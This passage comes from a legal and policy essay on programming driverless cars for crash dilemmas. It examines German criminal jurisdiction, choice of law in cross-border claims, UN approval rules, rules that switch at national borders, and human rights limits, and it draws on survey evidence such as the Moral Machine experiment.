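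The rules do impose some meaningful limits, however. The ban on personal characteristics rules out any planner that uses a pedestrian's age to rank lives, and an inspector can look for that in the code. The rule on occupants and outsiders also has an effect. Suppose a fence closes off the pavement and the manufacturer has given its passenger's life double weight. The weighted harm of hitting the wall then rises from 0.8 to 1.6, so the car brakes and hits the three pedestrians instead. An inspector who found that weight would have a clear reason to refuse approval. On the prevailing view, German criminal law also forbids the swerve, which the vehicle rules don't mention. The vehicle rules still don't determine which of the three trajectories a planner should take.

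Regulators can write more precise rules. Regulation 157 already contains a formula for when a car must avoid a vehicle that cuts in. A similar rule might forbid a car to swerve onto the pavement if the chance of hitting a person there exceeds 5%. The rule would have to specify how to check the estimate, because two companies' cars may give estimates as different as 5% and 15% for the same situation. The usual test is to collect many cases in which the car estimated 5% and see whether somebody was there in about one in twenty. These emergencies are so rare that most of the cases would have to come from ordinary driving or simulation.

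If legislators published a limit, they would also be telling the public how much danger a bystander has to accept. That is uncomfortable for any parliament and legally risky in Germany, where the Constitutional Court has struck down one statute that authorised killing in advance. Legislators can avoid this problem with vague wording, but the manufacturer still has to put a number in the code, and the public may never see it.

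An authority could instead keep the wording general and test what cars do. Chang and colleagues' benchmark does this for ordinary driving by running driving software through simulated scenes, some reconstructed from real collision reports, and scoring the results against ranked rules. An authority could add the scene with the walker and the wall and vary how clearly the sensors detect each person, but it would first have to decide which of the three trajectories counts as a pass.

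## Whose law governs a vehicle programmed in another country?

Suppose a company in California builds a driverless taxi and programs it to take the path with the fewest expected deaths. The French authorities approve the vehicle, and an operator in Strasbourg registers it in France and runs it on both banks of the Rhine. In Kehl, on the German side, two people step into the road, and the taxi swerves onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian.

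German criminal law applies to this death almost automatically. The law that governs the family's claim for damages is harder to predict, because it can depend on where the pedestrian lived and which court hears the case.

### The programmer in California

States generally apply their criminal law to whatever happens on their territory. Under section 9 of the German *Criminal Code*, an offence takes place wherever the offender acted and wherever any required result occurred. The required result in a homicide is a death, and the pedestrian died in Kehl. German criminal law therefore covers the engineer who wrote the rule, even if the engineer has never been to Germany. The taxi's French number plates make no difference. The Code applies to offences aboard German ships and aircraft anywhere in the world, but it has no similar rule for cars.

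The time of the offence depends only on when the offender acted, so a court would start from German law as it stood when the engineer wrote or released the rule, perhaps years before the crash. The engineer benefits if parliament has since relaxed the law. If parliament has tightened it, prosecutors can't apply the new version to the original programming, though they might charge a later failure to update the software.

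Section 9 also covers the reverse case. If an engineer in Stuttgart writes the rule and the car kills somebody in New York, German criminal law applies because the engineer acted in Germany. The victim's nationality is a weaker basis for applying German law. If a car programmed in California kills a German tourist in New York, section 7 applies German law only if the act is also an offence in New York. On the usual reading, a necessity defence that New York law accepts would block the German prosecution.

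The programmer of the taxi in Kehl can probably obey both German and French law by making the taxi brake. Germany forbids the swerve, while France probably permits it but doesn't require it. The two laws would conflict only if one of them required the swerve. American product liability law comes closest to requiring it, since the families of people in the lane can argue that the car should have swerved.

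Even then, the Californian company could use one rule at home and another in Kehl. The engineer in Stuttgart doesn't have that option. German criminal law forbids the engineer to write a rule that makes cars swerve, even if an American jury expects them to, because the writing takes place in Germany. A German court might give some weight to what American law allows, but section 9 doesn't require it to.

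Two courts could also reach opposite verdicts on the same death. French criminal law covers serious offences abroad if the victim is French, so if the pedestrian was French, a French court could accept a necessity defence where a German court would convict. Within the EU, a final acquittal in one state generally bars a second trial in another. Germany has reserved an exception for offences on its own territory, but lawyers dispute whether it is still valid.

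Bringing the programmer to trial is a separate problem. Extradition from the United States normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so an American court would consider how American law treats the swerve. Even without extradition, a Californian engineer would risk arrest while on holiday in Europe. In 2017 the FBI arrested Oliver Schmidt, a German Volkswagen manager, at Miami airport over the diesel emissions fraud, and an American court sentenced him to seven years in prison. The French approval might support a defence of unavoidable mistake about the law, but less strongly than German approval would, because French officials have no authority over what German criminal law permits.

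### Which law decides the family's claim?

The family can claim against the operator or the manufacturer. The operator's liability hardly depends on whether the swerve was right, because French and German law both require whoever runs a vehicle to compensate an injured pedestrian, even without proof of fault. The emergency decision rule matters more in a claim that the manufacturer designed the taxi badly.

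Lafuente Sánchez explains in *Automated vehicles, tort liability and Private international law* that claimants can sue a European defendant either where it is based or where the harmful event occurred. The family can therefore sue the operator in France or Germany. Whether European courts will hear a claim against the Californian manufacturer depends on national rules.

The court must then choose which country's law to apply. German courts use the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II. Article 4 selects the law of the country where the damage occurs, which for a personal injury is where the person was hurt. Relatives' claims for their own loss follow the same law, even if the relatives live in another country, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

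If the victim and the defendant live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. If the Strasbourg taxi ran over a Strasbourg resident in Kehl, the resident would have a claim against the operator under French law. A judge can depart from either rule if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2025) found that the general rule had caused few problems.

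Article 5 has a separate rule for products. If the manufacturer is based outside the victim's country, the court considers three countries in order: the one where the victim lived, the one where the buyer acquired the product, and the one where the damage occurred. It applies the law of the first one where the product was on sale. If the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen sales there, the law of the place where it is based applies, which here is California law.

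The place of death therefore comes last. If the manufacturer sells the taxi in France but not in Germany, French law governs the claim of a Kehl resident who died in Kehl. The Commission also records a dispute about whether "product" covers only nearly identical items or anything of the same type. If the company sells French and German versions with different emergency decision rules, a court might have to decide whether the two are the same product.

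Whichever law governs the claim, Article 17 requires the court to consider, "as a matter of fact" and where appropriate, the safety and conduct rules that applied when the event behind the claim happened, in the place where it happened. That place was easier to identify when the person who made the decision was driving the car. In a claim against the operator, the event is presumably the swerve in Kehl, so a judge applying French law would still consider German traffic rules. If the complaint is about the design, the event could be the programming in California, which has no rule on dilemmas.

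French courts use different rules because Article 28 of Rome II lets states keep older treaties, and France has kept the *Convention on the law applicable to traffic accidents* (1971, United Nations Treaty Series), usually called the 1971 Hague Convention. The Commission counts thirteen EU states that apply it. HCCH, the organisation that drafted the treaty, lists eight more members outside the EU in *Convention of 4 May 1971 on the Law Applicable to Traffic Accidents*.

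| Rules for traffic accidents | States |
|---|---|
| 1971 Hague Convention | Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Czech Republic, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain; outside the EU, Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, Morocco, North Macedonia, Serbia, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| Rome II | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Malta, Portugal, Romania, Sweden |
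| National rules | Denmark |

The Convention also applies the law of the place of the accident by default, but its main exception depends on where the vehicle is registered. If only one vehicle is involved, the law of the state of registration governs the claim of a pedestrian who lives in that state. If several are involved, the exception applies only when all are registered in the same state. In every case, Article 7 requires courts to consider the traffic rules at the place of the accident.

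The Convention does not cover manufacturers, so for them French courts use a second Hague Convention, from 1973, which has eleven parties. The 1973 Convention applies the law of the place of injury if the victim also lived there. If the victim lived elsewhere and had not bought the product, it generally applies the law of the manufacturer's principal place of business, unless the claimant chooses the law of the place of injury.

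The next table assumes that the taxi is on sale in both countries and that the court accepts the case.

| Victim and defendant | Law in a German court | Law in a French court |
|---|---|---|
| Kehl resident against the operator | German | German |
| Strasbourg resident against the operator | French | French |
| The same, but the taxi also hits a van registered in Germany | French | German |
| Kehl resident against the manufacturer | German | German |
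| Strasbourg resident against the manufacturer | French | Californian, unless the family chooses German |

In the third row, each court applies the other country's law because the German court looks at where the parties live, while the French court looks at the number plates. In practice the results may be less consistent, because courts often overlook the 1971 Convention, according to the Commission.

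Lafuente Sánchez argues that the 1971 Convention's exclusion of vehicle manufacturers need not extend to makers of components such as software. A French court could then apply the 1971 Convention to a company that wrote only the software and another convention to the car maker, even if both helped design the same swerve. That result is hard to defend, since the victim's family has the same complaint against both.

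*Law Applicable to Liability for Damages Due to Traffic Accidents* (Swierczynski and Żarnowiec, 2020) criticises the combination of Rome II and the two conventions as too complicated and recommends revising it. Thomas Kadner Graziano's 2016 study for the European Parliament, which the European Parliamentary Research Service summarises, proposed using Rome II whenever both sides are domiciled in EU states. That would remove the odd result in the third row but wouldn't apply to a manufacturer in California.

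The choice of law would matter less if national laws were more alike. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence, but formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). A new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. Courts must still decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect, and therefore whether a taxi that swerves onto a pavement is defective.

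### Can Germany refuse a vehicle that France approved?

Under the UN's 1958 Agreement, a state that applies a UN regulation must accept approvals that other participating states grant under that regulation, without repeating the tests. Once Regulation 185 on driverless vehicles is in force, a vehicle approved in France could therefore be sold in Germany and Japan too. EU law has a similar effect for approvals under the EU's own rules.

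States can stay out of a regulation. According to the United Nations notice on Regulation 185, the regulation will not take effect for a party that objects to it or, initially, for a party that gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from the date it enters into force. A party can also leave later with a year's notice. But a state that stays out gives up the whole regulation, even if it objects only to how cars behave in emergencies.

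Refusing a single approved model is harder. The Agreement lets a state halt sales of vehicles that don't match the approved type or don't meet the regulation, until the approving authority has the fault corrected. The taxi in Kehl matched its type, since it swerved as its designers intended, so Germany would have to argue that the swerve breaks the regulation. UN News reports that manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and German traffic law forbids driving on the pavement. But French law does too, so the two authorities would be arguing about necessity, and it isn't clear that a criminal defence counts as a traffic rule.

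During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also covered authorities that receive another country's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the British delegate replied that it covered only authorities that grant approvals. When it grants an approval, the French authority might therefore have to judge whether a car's behaviour complies with German law, in which it has little expertise.

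Germany has more control over where the taxi drives. Its Road Traffic Act allows a driverless vehicle to operate only in an area that the competent state authority has approved. Officials in Baden-Württemberg could refuse to include Kehl or require the taxi to use a different emergency decision rule there. The *Convention on Road Traffic* requires countries to admit many foreign vehicles "in international traffic", but it does not remove this control. Under a 2022 amendment, an automated driving system counts as a vehicle's driver only in a country whose technical and operating rules it meets. Differences like this help explain why the car industry asked at the UN forum for more harmonisation of rules on use.

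The manufacturer could reply that a ban on use makes its approval worthless and restricts the free movement of goods. Germany could cite the *Omega* case of 2004 as a precedent. The European Court of Justice let Bonn ban a laser game that simulated killing, although the game was lawful in Britain. The court accepted that Germany could rely on human dignity even though other states did not interpret it the same way. But the game was not subject to common EU safety rules. The more precisely the EU regulates what cars do in emergencies, the less room Germany will have for a separate rule.

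The 1998 Agreement avoids much of this dispute because it does not provide for mutual recognition. Its members vote on a global technical regulation, and each then decides how much of it to write into national law. Sidley notes that the driverless regulation gives countries some flexibility to fit it to their own legal systems. The United States or China could therefore add a rule on dilemmas without rejecting another country's approval. Manufacturers, however, cannot rely on a French approval to sell the taxi in California, or on an American manufacturer's own certification to sell it in France.

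### Switching rules at the border

The company could give the taxi two emergency decision rules and have it choose between them by location. The car would combine satellite navigation with wheel sensors and landmarks to locate itself on a map that marks each country's territory, then load the local rule into the planner. The perception software could stay the same. In Kehl, the planner might first reject any path that moves danger onto uninvolved people, while in Strasbourg it might only minimise expected deaths.

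Each variant needs its own tests, because a change of priorities can alter the car's behaviour in unexpected ways. Engineers also have to test the switch from one variant to another, with emergencies that begin just before, during and after it. If a company runs 500 emergency scenarios 20 times each for every variant, with different sensor errors each time, five variants need 50,000 simulations. There are 20 possible switches between the five variants, and testing each switch in 100 border scenarios, 20 times per scenario, adds 40,000 simulations.

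Computers can run that many simulations quickly, but the manufacturer must also show that the simulations match reality. UNECE's draft guidance on the new regulations covers safety cases and the credibility of simulations. The taxi's safety case would have to cover both rules and the switch between them. Experience on the road would add little evidence, because the variants differ only in emergencies that almost never happen. The car should also record which rule was active. If one software version contains both, an investigator can't tell from the version number alone which rule the car was following when it killed the pedestrian.

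Small position errors are unlikely to matter much. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 metres. A taxi 5 metres inside Germany would then have about a 5% chance of placing itself in France, and at 10 metres less than 0.1%. At 50 km/h, the taxi covers the 20 metres around the border in about 1.4 seconds, and an emergency in that interval is extremely unlikely. The problem would be greater in Baarle, where the border between Belgium and the Netherlands runs through streets and houses.

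Errors that last for a whole trip are more serious.

| Failure | Result in Kehl | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The map is out of date or the German rule fails to load | The taxi uses the French rule throughout the trip | Stop before the border unless the car confirms that the German rule is active |
| Someone transmits false satellite signals | The taxi may apply the rule of any country | Compare the position with cameras and wheel sensors |
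| The car loses its position | The taxi may not know which rule applies | Use the stricter rule until it finds its position again |
| Germany changes its law | The taxi follows an outdated rule | Give each rule an expiry date and require an update |

Even when a car's position is known exactly, it can hit someone across the border. A car braking hard from 50 km/h takes about 12 metres to stop, so an emergency can begin in France and end in Germany. Suppose the taxi is still in France, with two people in its lane and a walker on the German side of the border. If the taxi applies the French rule and kills the walker, the death occurs in Germany and section 9 applies. The planner therefore needs the location of each endangered person as well as the car's.

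The location of the collision doesn't always determine which law applies either. If the taxi hits the walker in France and the walker dies in a German hospital, the result of the homicide occurs in Germany. German criminal law then covers the programmer, although Rome II would still treat France as the place of injury. No software can predict where an injured person will die, but the company could reduce this risk by using the German rule on both banks.

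## Does human rights law leave states free to choose different rules?

France, Germany, Britain, Italy, Spain and most other European states are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention probably leaves them free to choose different rules on whether a car may kill one person to save two, although a law that forbids cars from swerving into bystanders is easier to defend than one that requires them to. The European Court of Human Rights has never ruled on how a car should choose between victims, and the nearest case it has decided concerns a theatre siege. The clearest common limit is the ban on discrimination, which also applies outside Europe.

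### Two duties in one article

Article 2 of the Convention protects the right to life and gives states two duties. The first is not to take life. A state may use force that kills only when it is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone against unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection.

The other duty is to protect people from known dangers. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011) explains that this duty arises when the authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to life and had some control over the situation. They need only take feasible measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on them. States must also regulate dangerous activities before any particular person is at risk. In a 2019 case about a crash in Romania, the Court held that this includes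 measures to keep the roads safe and minimise the number of accidents.

A law on emergency decision rules can bring these duties into conflict. If parliament requires cars to minimise expected deaths, the car on the country road swerves, and the walker's family can complain that the state ordered the killing. If parliament forbids the swerve, the families of the two people in the lane can complain that the state stopped the car from saving them. If parliament does nothing, whoever loses a relative can complain that it left the decision to a company. Making the car choose at random doesn't solve this either, because more people would die on average than if the car always spared the larger group.

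But the duties are not equally strict. A state that forbids the swerve has to defend a failure to save people, and is judged by what it could feasibly have done. A state that requires the swerve may have to show that the swerve was absolutely necessary for one of the three listed purposes. None of them fits, because a car that cannot stop in time is not committing unlawful violence. The strict test applies only if passing the law counts as the state taking the walker's life. The case for applying it is stronger if the state owns the vehicle, as it might a police car or a city bus.

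### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002, more than forty armed Chechen separatists took more than 900 people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow. They rigged the building with explosives, placed eighteen suicide bombers among the audience and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Early on 26 October, security forces pumped a narcotic gas into the auditorium through the ventilation system and stormed the building once the bombers were unconscious. No bomb went off and most of the hostages survived, but by the end of the year investigators had counted 129 dead, only three of whom died from gunshots.

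Official experts in Russia found no direct causal link between the gas and the deaths. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this finding, calling it unthinkable that 125 people of different ages and states of health had died almost simultaneously of illnesses they already had. It then judged each stage of the operation separately. It accepted the decision to storm the theatre, because the authorities had every reason to see storming it as the "lesser evil" when the attackers might kill everyone.

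The Court also held that using gas was not disproportionate, although the Russian government admitted that it had expected some hostages to die and that no single dose could suit both fit attackers and hostages weakened by three days without proper food. The judges reasoned that the gas was dangerous but not meant to kill, that it made an explosion less likely, and that it left the hostages "a high chance of survival". They contrasted the case with the German judgment of 2006 on hijacked aircraft, whose passengers would have had no such chance.

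About one hostage in seven died, so the survival rate was roughly 86%, though the judges did not say what figure counts as high. The walker on the country road has a 55% chance of surviving the swerve. More importantly, the gas endangered the same people it was meant to save. If the bombs would otherwise have killed everyone, the gas improved every hostage's chance of survival, whereas the swerve reduces the walker's. The siege also involved defending people from unlawful violence, which is one of the purposes listed in article 2. The judgment therefore supports dangerous measures that improve the chances of everyone already at risk, but gives little support for steering at a bystander.

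The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia on the rescue. It examined this stage more strictly because the authorities had had about two days to plan it and controlled the area outside the theatre. The authorities had prepared for bullet and blast wounds, so they reinforced the hospitals mostly with surgeons rather than toxicologists. Most medics learned about the gas only when they saw the victims. The mass evacuation began at least an hour and twenty minutes after the gas was released, and rescuers laid many unconscious people on their backs, which put them at risk of choking. One hospital received 213 patients within half an hour, while another, 20 metres from the theatre, took far fewer than planned. The Court also found that Russia had not properly investigated its own officials' conduct.

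A legislature has years to plan for car crashes, so its choices should also face the stricter review. A state that set rules for whom cars should hit but let them take blind bends too fast would have neglected the easier way to save lives. The duty to investigate is another reason to make cars record rejected trajectories, which the EU rules do not require.

### Poland's ruling on hijacked aircraft

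The Convention sets a minimum, and national constitutions can protect life more strictly. On 30 September 2008, five judges of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal unanimously struck down a provision that let the authorities destroy a civil aircraft. According to the Tribunal's summary, *Możliwość zestrzelenia samolotu pasażerskiego* (2008), the authorities could do so if state security required it and air defence commanders concluded that someone was using the aircraft unlawfully, in particular for a terrorist attack. The word "unlawfully" was so vague that it could have covered smuggling.

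The Tribunal accepted that the right to life is not absolute. It adopted the European test of absolute necessity and also required symmetry between what the state sacrifices and what it saves. The state may therefore never take a life to protect property, public morals or even other people's health. Saving lives satisfies this requirement, but the judges still would not let the state kill the passengers. They held that nobody may value a life by age, health or the time it has left. They added that the danger to people on the ground is nearly always hypothetical, while the passengers face practically certain death. On most approaches to Polish airports, the air force would not have had time to make a proper decision and carry it out.

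The Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) also addressed the conflict between the two duties. It reasoned that the state must protect both the people on the ground and the people on board, but may not intentionally kill innocent people on board even if it fails to protect those on the ground. In the country road case, this reasoning would put the walker's claim ahead of those of the two people in the lane. The argument about certainty is weaker there, because neither path is certain to kill anyone.

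Szczepański (2012), in *The Constitutional Tribunal and terrorism*, notes that after the ruling the authorities could still rely on the defence of necessity if passengers were on board, and on self-defence if the aircraft carried only attackers. They could not rely on a statute authorising the killing in advance, which is also what a manufacturer would want for a programmed swerve.

### Does article 2 forbid saving the larger group?

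In *Das Trolley-Problem im Spannungsfeld autonomer Fahrzeuge* (2017), the Austrian lawyer Iris Eisenberger argues that nobody may program a car to take the path that kills the fewest people, because offsetting lives against each other violates the right to life and human dignity. The European Convention on Human Rights has constitutional rank in Austria, so if she is right, an ordinary Austrian statute could not require such a program.

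Lando Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, concludes that article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights neither requires nor forbids a rule that protects the larger group. He notes that the Convention, unlike the German constitution, does not expressly guarantee dignity, and that crash software compares probabilities of harm and does not target anyone for killing. He also relies on the argument that all road users could agree to such a rule in advance. He suggests that the duty to protect life may favour the larger group when the smaller one is almost certain to die.

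Eisenberger's ban is too broad if it covers every program that counts lives. The Russian authorities expected to lose some hostages to save the rest, and the Court accepted their use of gas. Her ban would also treat a 2% risk to a bystander like a certain death. It is most convincing when the car would steer at someone who was not in danger and would probably kill them.

Kirchmair's position has a gap, because he concedes that none of the purposes listed in article 2 covers a dilemma on the road. If a law requiring the swerve counts as the state's own use of lethal force, it is invalid on that ground alone. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2017) argues in *Autonomous Driving* that a state regulating traffic is protecting the right to life rather than interfering with it, and so may, but need not, require cars to minimise deaths. Her argument would avoid this problem, but it is easier to accept for speed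 limits and brakes than for a statute that specifies when a car must drive at somebody.

Another argument relies on article 2's statement that no one shall be deprived of life "intentionally". In the English case of the conjoined twins, Lord Justice Robert Walker read this as covering only acts whose purpose is to cause death. On that reading, the swerve is not an intentional killing. But the European Court also applies article 2 to force that kills unintentionally, as it did with the gas, so if the state is responsible for the force, it must still pass the test of absolute necessity.

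Kirchmair also compares crash rules with the law of war, which permits an attack despite civilian deaths if they are proportionate to the military advantage. The comparison gives his argument little support because the Convention has a separate exception for deaths from lawful acts of war, which suggests that peacetime deaths need a different justification.

His argument from the margin of appreciation, the discretion that the Court leaves to national authorities, is stronger. Cases about the beginning and end of life support it better than the theatre case, where Russia received that discretion for decisions made by surprise and under great time pressure. Legislators don't work under those conditions. In 2004 the Court let states decide when the right to life begins, and in 2015 it let France decide how to regulate the withdrawal of artificial feeding from a patient, partly because European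 states disagreed. They also disagree about necessity, so the Court would probably accept a law that forbids the swerve, and perhaps one that merely permits it. It is much less clear that it would accept a law that requires the car to kill a bystander.

Kirchmair thinks article 2 also obliges states to pass some rule on dilemmas, since companies should not make life-and-death decisions. That probably overstates the duty. The Court usually lets states choose how to protect life, so general criminal law and product safety rules may be enough. Von Ungern-Sternberg can conceive of a duty to save the larger group only when the numbers differ hugely, such as a hundred people against one, and doubts that a car would ever face such a choice.

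### Discrimination as the common limit

States have much less freedom to rank people by personal characteristics. Article 14 of the Convention prohibits discrimination in the protection of Convention rights, including the right to life. Von Ungern-Sternberg argues that states must also outlaw manufacturers' settings that select victims by race, sex, age or similar features. If she is right, the bans in the German and EU vehicle rules are required, and European states without such a ban must add one.

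Popular support would not make such a setting lawful. In the Moral Machine experiment, more than two million people chose online whom a car should spare, from characters who included children, old people, doctors and homeless people. Kirchmair cites such surveys in favour of saving the larger group. In a later book that Hölzer reviews, he and Norbert Paulo write that "we the people have to decide who to save". Kochupillai, Lütge and Poszler, whose article the Munich research institute IEAI summarises, object that policies based on the experiment's findings would violate the equal right to life. That objection is strong against preferences for the young or the successful, but weaker against a preference for the larger group, which counts each person once.

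The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, places similar limits on countries such as the United States, Canada, Japan, India and Israel. Article 6 forbids states to deprive anyone of life "arbitrarily" but gives no closed list of permitted purposes. A law requiring the swerve would be easier to defend under that wording than under the European text, particularly if parliament had debated and published it in advance. Articles 2 and 26 prohibit discrimination. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, stated in 2018 that depriving someone of life on a discriminatory basis is always arbitrary, and listed age and disability among the prohibited grounds. The Committee's comments are influential but not binding, and the United States has declared that its courts cannot apply the Covenant directly.

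China has signed but not ratified the Covenant, and the United Arab Emirates has not joined it. Both have joined the UN conventions on race, women and disability, and every country in this comparison is a party to the convention on race. A rule that protected people of one race over another would therefore be unlawful in all these countries.

Age is the hardest case because no worldwide treaty deals specifically with age discrimination, and law often treats children differently for good reason. A state that wanted cars to spare a child over an adult could cite the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes children's interests a primary consideration. But that treaty does not say that an adult's life is worth less, and a state can protect children in other ways, such as making cars slow down near schools.

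Even a car that ignores these features may affect groups differently. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites research showing that when two cars collide, a woman driving one is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age driving the other. A 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A planner that used these figures would tend to steer towards the people more likely to survive, as under the EU rule on vulnerable road users. Here those people are men and the young. A planner that ignored the figures would underestimate the danger to women and older people. Bans on direct discrimination favour ignoring the figures, but regulators could still require every car to be designed to protect women and older people better.

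### Which differences can remain?

Within these limits, legislators still have to decide who shares the danger when a car cannot stop. Von Ungern-Sternberg describes several possible groups: everyone the car could reach, all road users including people on pavements, people on the roadway, or only people in the car's lane. Each option treats lives as equal but exposes different people to a deliberate change of course. She thinks predictability is a good reason to choose a narrow group, because people can then know where a car will not go.

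| A state's rule | Likely position under human rights law |
|---|---|
| Rank people by race or sex | Ruled out |
| Rank people by age, health or disability | Ruled out on the better view, with age the most open to argument |
| Never steer at a bystander, whatever the numbers | Allowed |
| Save the most people among those who share a danger | Probably allowed, though no court has decided it for cars |
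| Permit a swerve into a bystander to save more people | Uncertain in Europe; easier to defend under the Covenant |
| Require that swerve | Doubtful in Europe; open to argument under the Covenant |
| Have no special rule for dilemmas | Probably allowed if other laws protect life and prevent discrimination |

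## Should emergency behaviour follow local law?

Human rights law probably lets one European state forbid cars from swerving into bystanders while its neighbour permits it. Such a difference would not by itself mean that a car should behave differently on each side of the border. A manufacturer could adapt the emergency decision rule to each country or look for a single rule that is lawful in all of them.

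### The case for local rules

The simplest argument for local rules is that a company operating cars in Germany must obey German law even if it disagrees with it. No company may ignore a speed limit because a neighbouring country has a higher one.

But the law on emergencies is rarely as definite as a speed limit. Most vehicle rules don't mention the number of people at risk, and criminal codes mainly determine what drivers may do without punishment, not what they must do. French law, for example, probably permits the swerve on the country road but doesn't require it. A company that made its cars swerve in France would be making its own choice, even if it called this compliance with French law.

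The democratic argument for following local law is better. People disagree about whether a car may sacrifice one person for several, and an elected parliament has more authority to decide than a company's engineers. Parliaments in different countries already reach different answers on abortion and assisted dying.

The main objection to following local law is that borders are morally arbitrary. A walker in Strasbourg has the same interest in staying alive as a walker across the border in Kehl. This objection is weaker than it seems, because speed limits, drink-driving limits and hospital budgets also affect who dies, and hardly anyone wants them to be the same in every country. The objection is stronger when the car deliberately steers at somebody. The democratic argument for following local law applies only where a parliament has decided the question. Germany's parliament did not address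 the number of people at risk in its 2021 statute, and most other parliaments have not considered dilemmas at all. A car that followed local law would therefore mostly be following old necessity provisions that legislators wrote for people acting in fear.

Predictability is a reason for a simple rule that is the same everywhere. A pedestrian who is sure that cars never mount the pavement, for example, can stay safe by staying on it. Local rules might also help people know what to expect, but few people know their own country's law of necessity, and visitors know even less.

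Local variants also require more testing and add new ways to fail. Suppose a fleet meets one emergency like the country road case every billion miles. Swerving reduces expected deaths from 0.64 to 0.45, so a local variant that permits it saves about one life every 5 billion miles. A fault in the software that switches between variants would cancel that benefit if it killed one person over the same distance.

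### What people say they want

The democratic argument would be stronger if citizens of different countries wanted different emergency rules. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) provides the largest body of evidence on this question. Visitors to a website saw drawings of a driverless car that was bound to kill somebody, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

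The researchers varied nine factors and measured the strength of each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For group size, the probability that people spared the larger group was 0.51 higher than the probability that they spared the smaller one, so the larger group survived in about three choices out of four. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine results.

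| Preference | Strength |
|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| Law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| High social status over low | 0.35 |
| Fit people over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

Countries fell into three clusters according to their answers. The Western cluster includes North America and many European countries, the Eastern cluster includes many countries in the Far East, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America and countries with French influence. People in the Eastern cluster gave much less weight to sparing the young. Hölzer notes that too few Africans took part to form a cluster of their own.

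These figures have several weaknesses as a guide to law. Visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. They also knew for certain who would die, and PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians* contrasts this certainty with real roads. Most importantly for a lawyer, every character was either crossing the road or in the car, so the strong preference for saving more lives may not extend to killing a bystander on a footpath.

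In 2020 the same group published answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries to the switch, footbridge and loop versions of the trolley problem. In the loop, the side track leads back to the five people, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one. In every country, people approved most of turning the trolley at the switch, less of the loop, and least of pushing the man off the footbridge. Worldwide, about four in five approved of the switch and about half of the push. Approval was lower in several East Asian countries. The researchers linked this to low relational mobility, which means that people there find it harder to leave old relationships and form new ones, and so may have more to lose by seeming callous.

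A larger team led by Bence Bago followed in 2022 with a study of about 27,500 people in 45 countries. In every cluster, people were less willing to approve of a sacrifice when it required physical force on the victim. The team found no strong link between a country's individualism or collectivism and its people's answers. This counts against a popular explanation of the Moral Machine results, that people in collectivist countries care less about how many lives are saved. The Truth About Cars' *Global Survey Reveals Who We'd Prefer to Sacrifice* (2018) repeats that explanation.

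The level of approval also depends heavily on wording. An earlier study cited by Hölzer found that only about 10% of people accepted the push, compared with half in 2020. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment in which the odds that people would sacrifice one person for five were nearly 20 times higher when the text spelled out every consequence of both options. Because wording can change the results this much, a difference of a few points between two countries is a poor basis for making two versions of a car.

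### An option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine did not let people choose to treat both groups equally. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this omission had created some of the preferences the experiment found. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program cars, and gave about half of them a third option, to treat the two groups equally. A second study, with 843 Americans, reworded that option because the original did not mention killing. In the new version, the car decided whom to kill without considering, for example, whether someone was a man or a woman.

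| Question | Only two options | Equal option, first wording | Equal option, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 77.3% equal, 22.2% save children | 61.1% equal, 38.8% save children |
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% equal | 92.6% equal |
| More people or fewer | 99.6% save more | 39.7% equal, 60.0% save more | 17.9% equal, 81.6% save more |

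When people could decline to choose, the preference for saving women nearly vanished, but the preference for saving more lives remained. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, sex and status.

Hölzer disputes the last figure in the table, which Paulo and Kirchmair use in their book to argue that most people want cars to save the larger group. Hölzer checked the supplement to the study and found the numbers reversed, with 81.6% for equal treatment and 17.9% for saving more lives. If that were right, the book would lose one of its main pieces of evidence.

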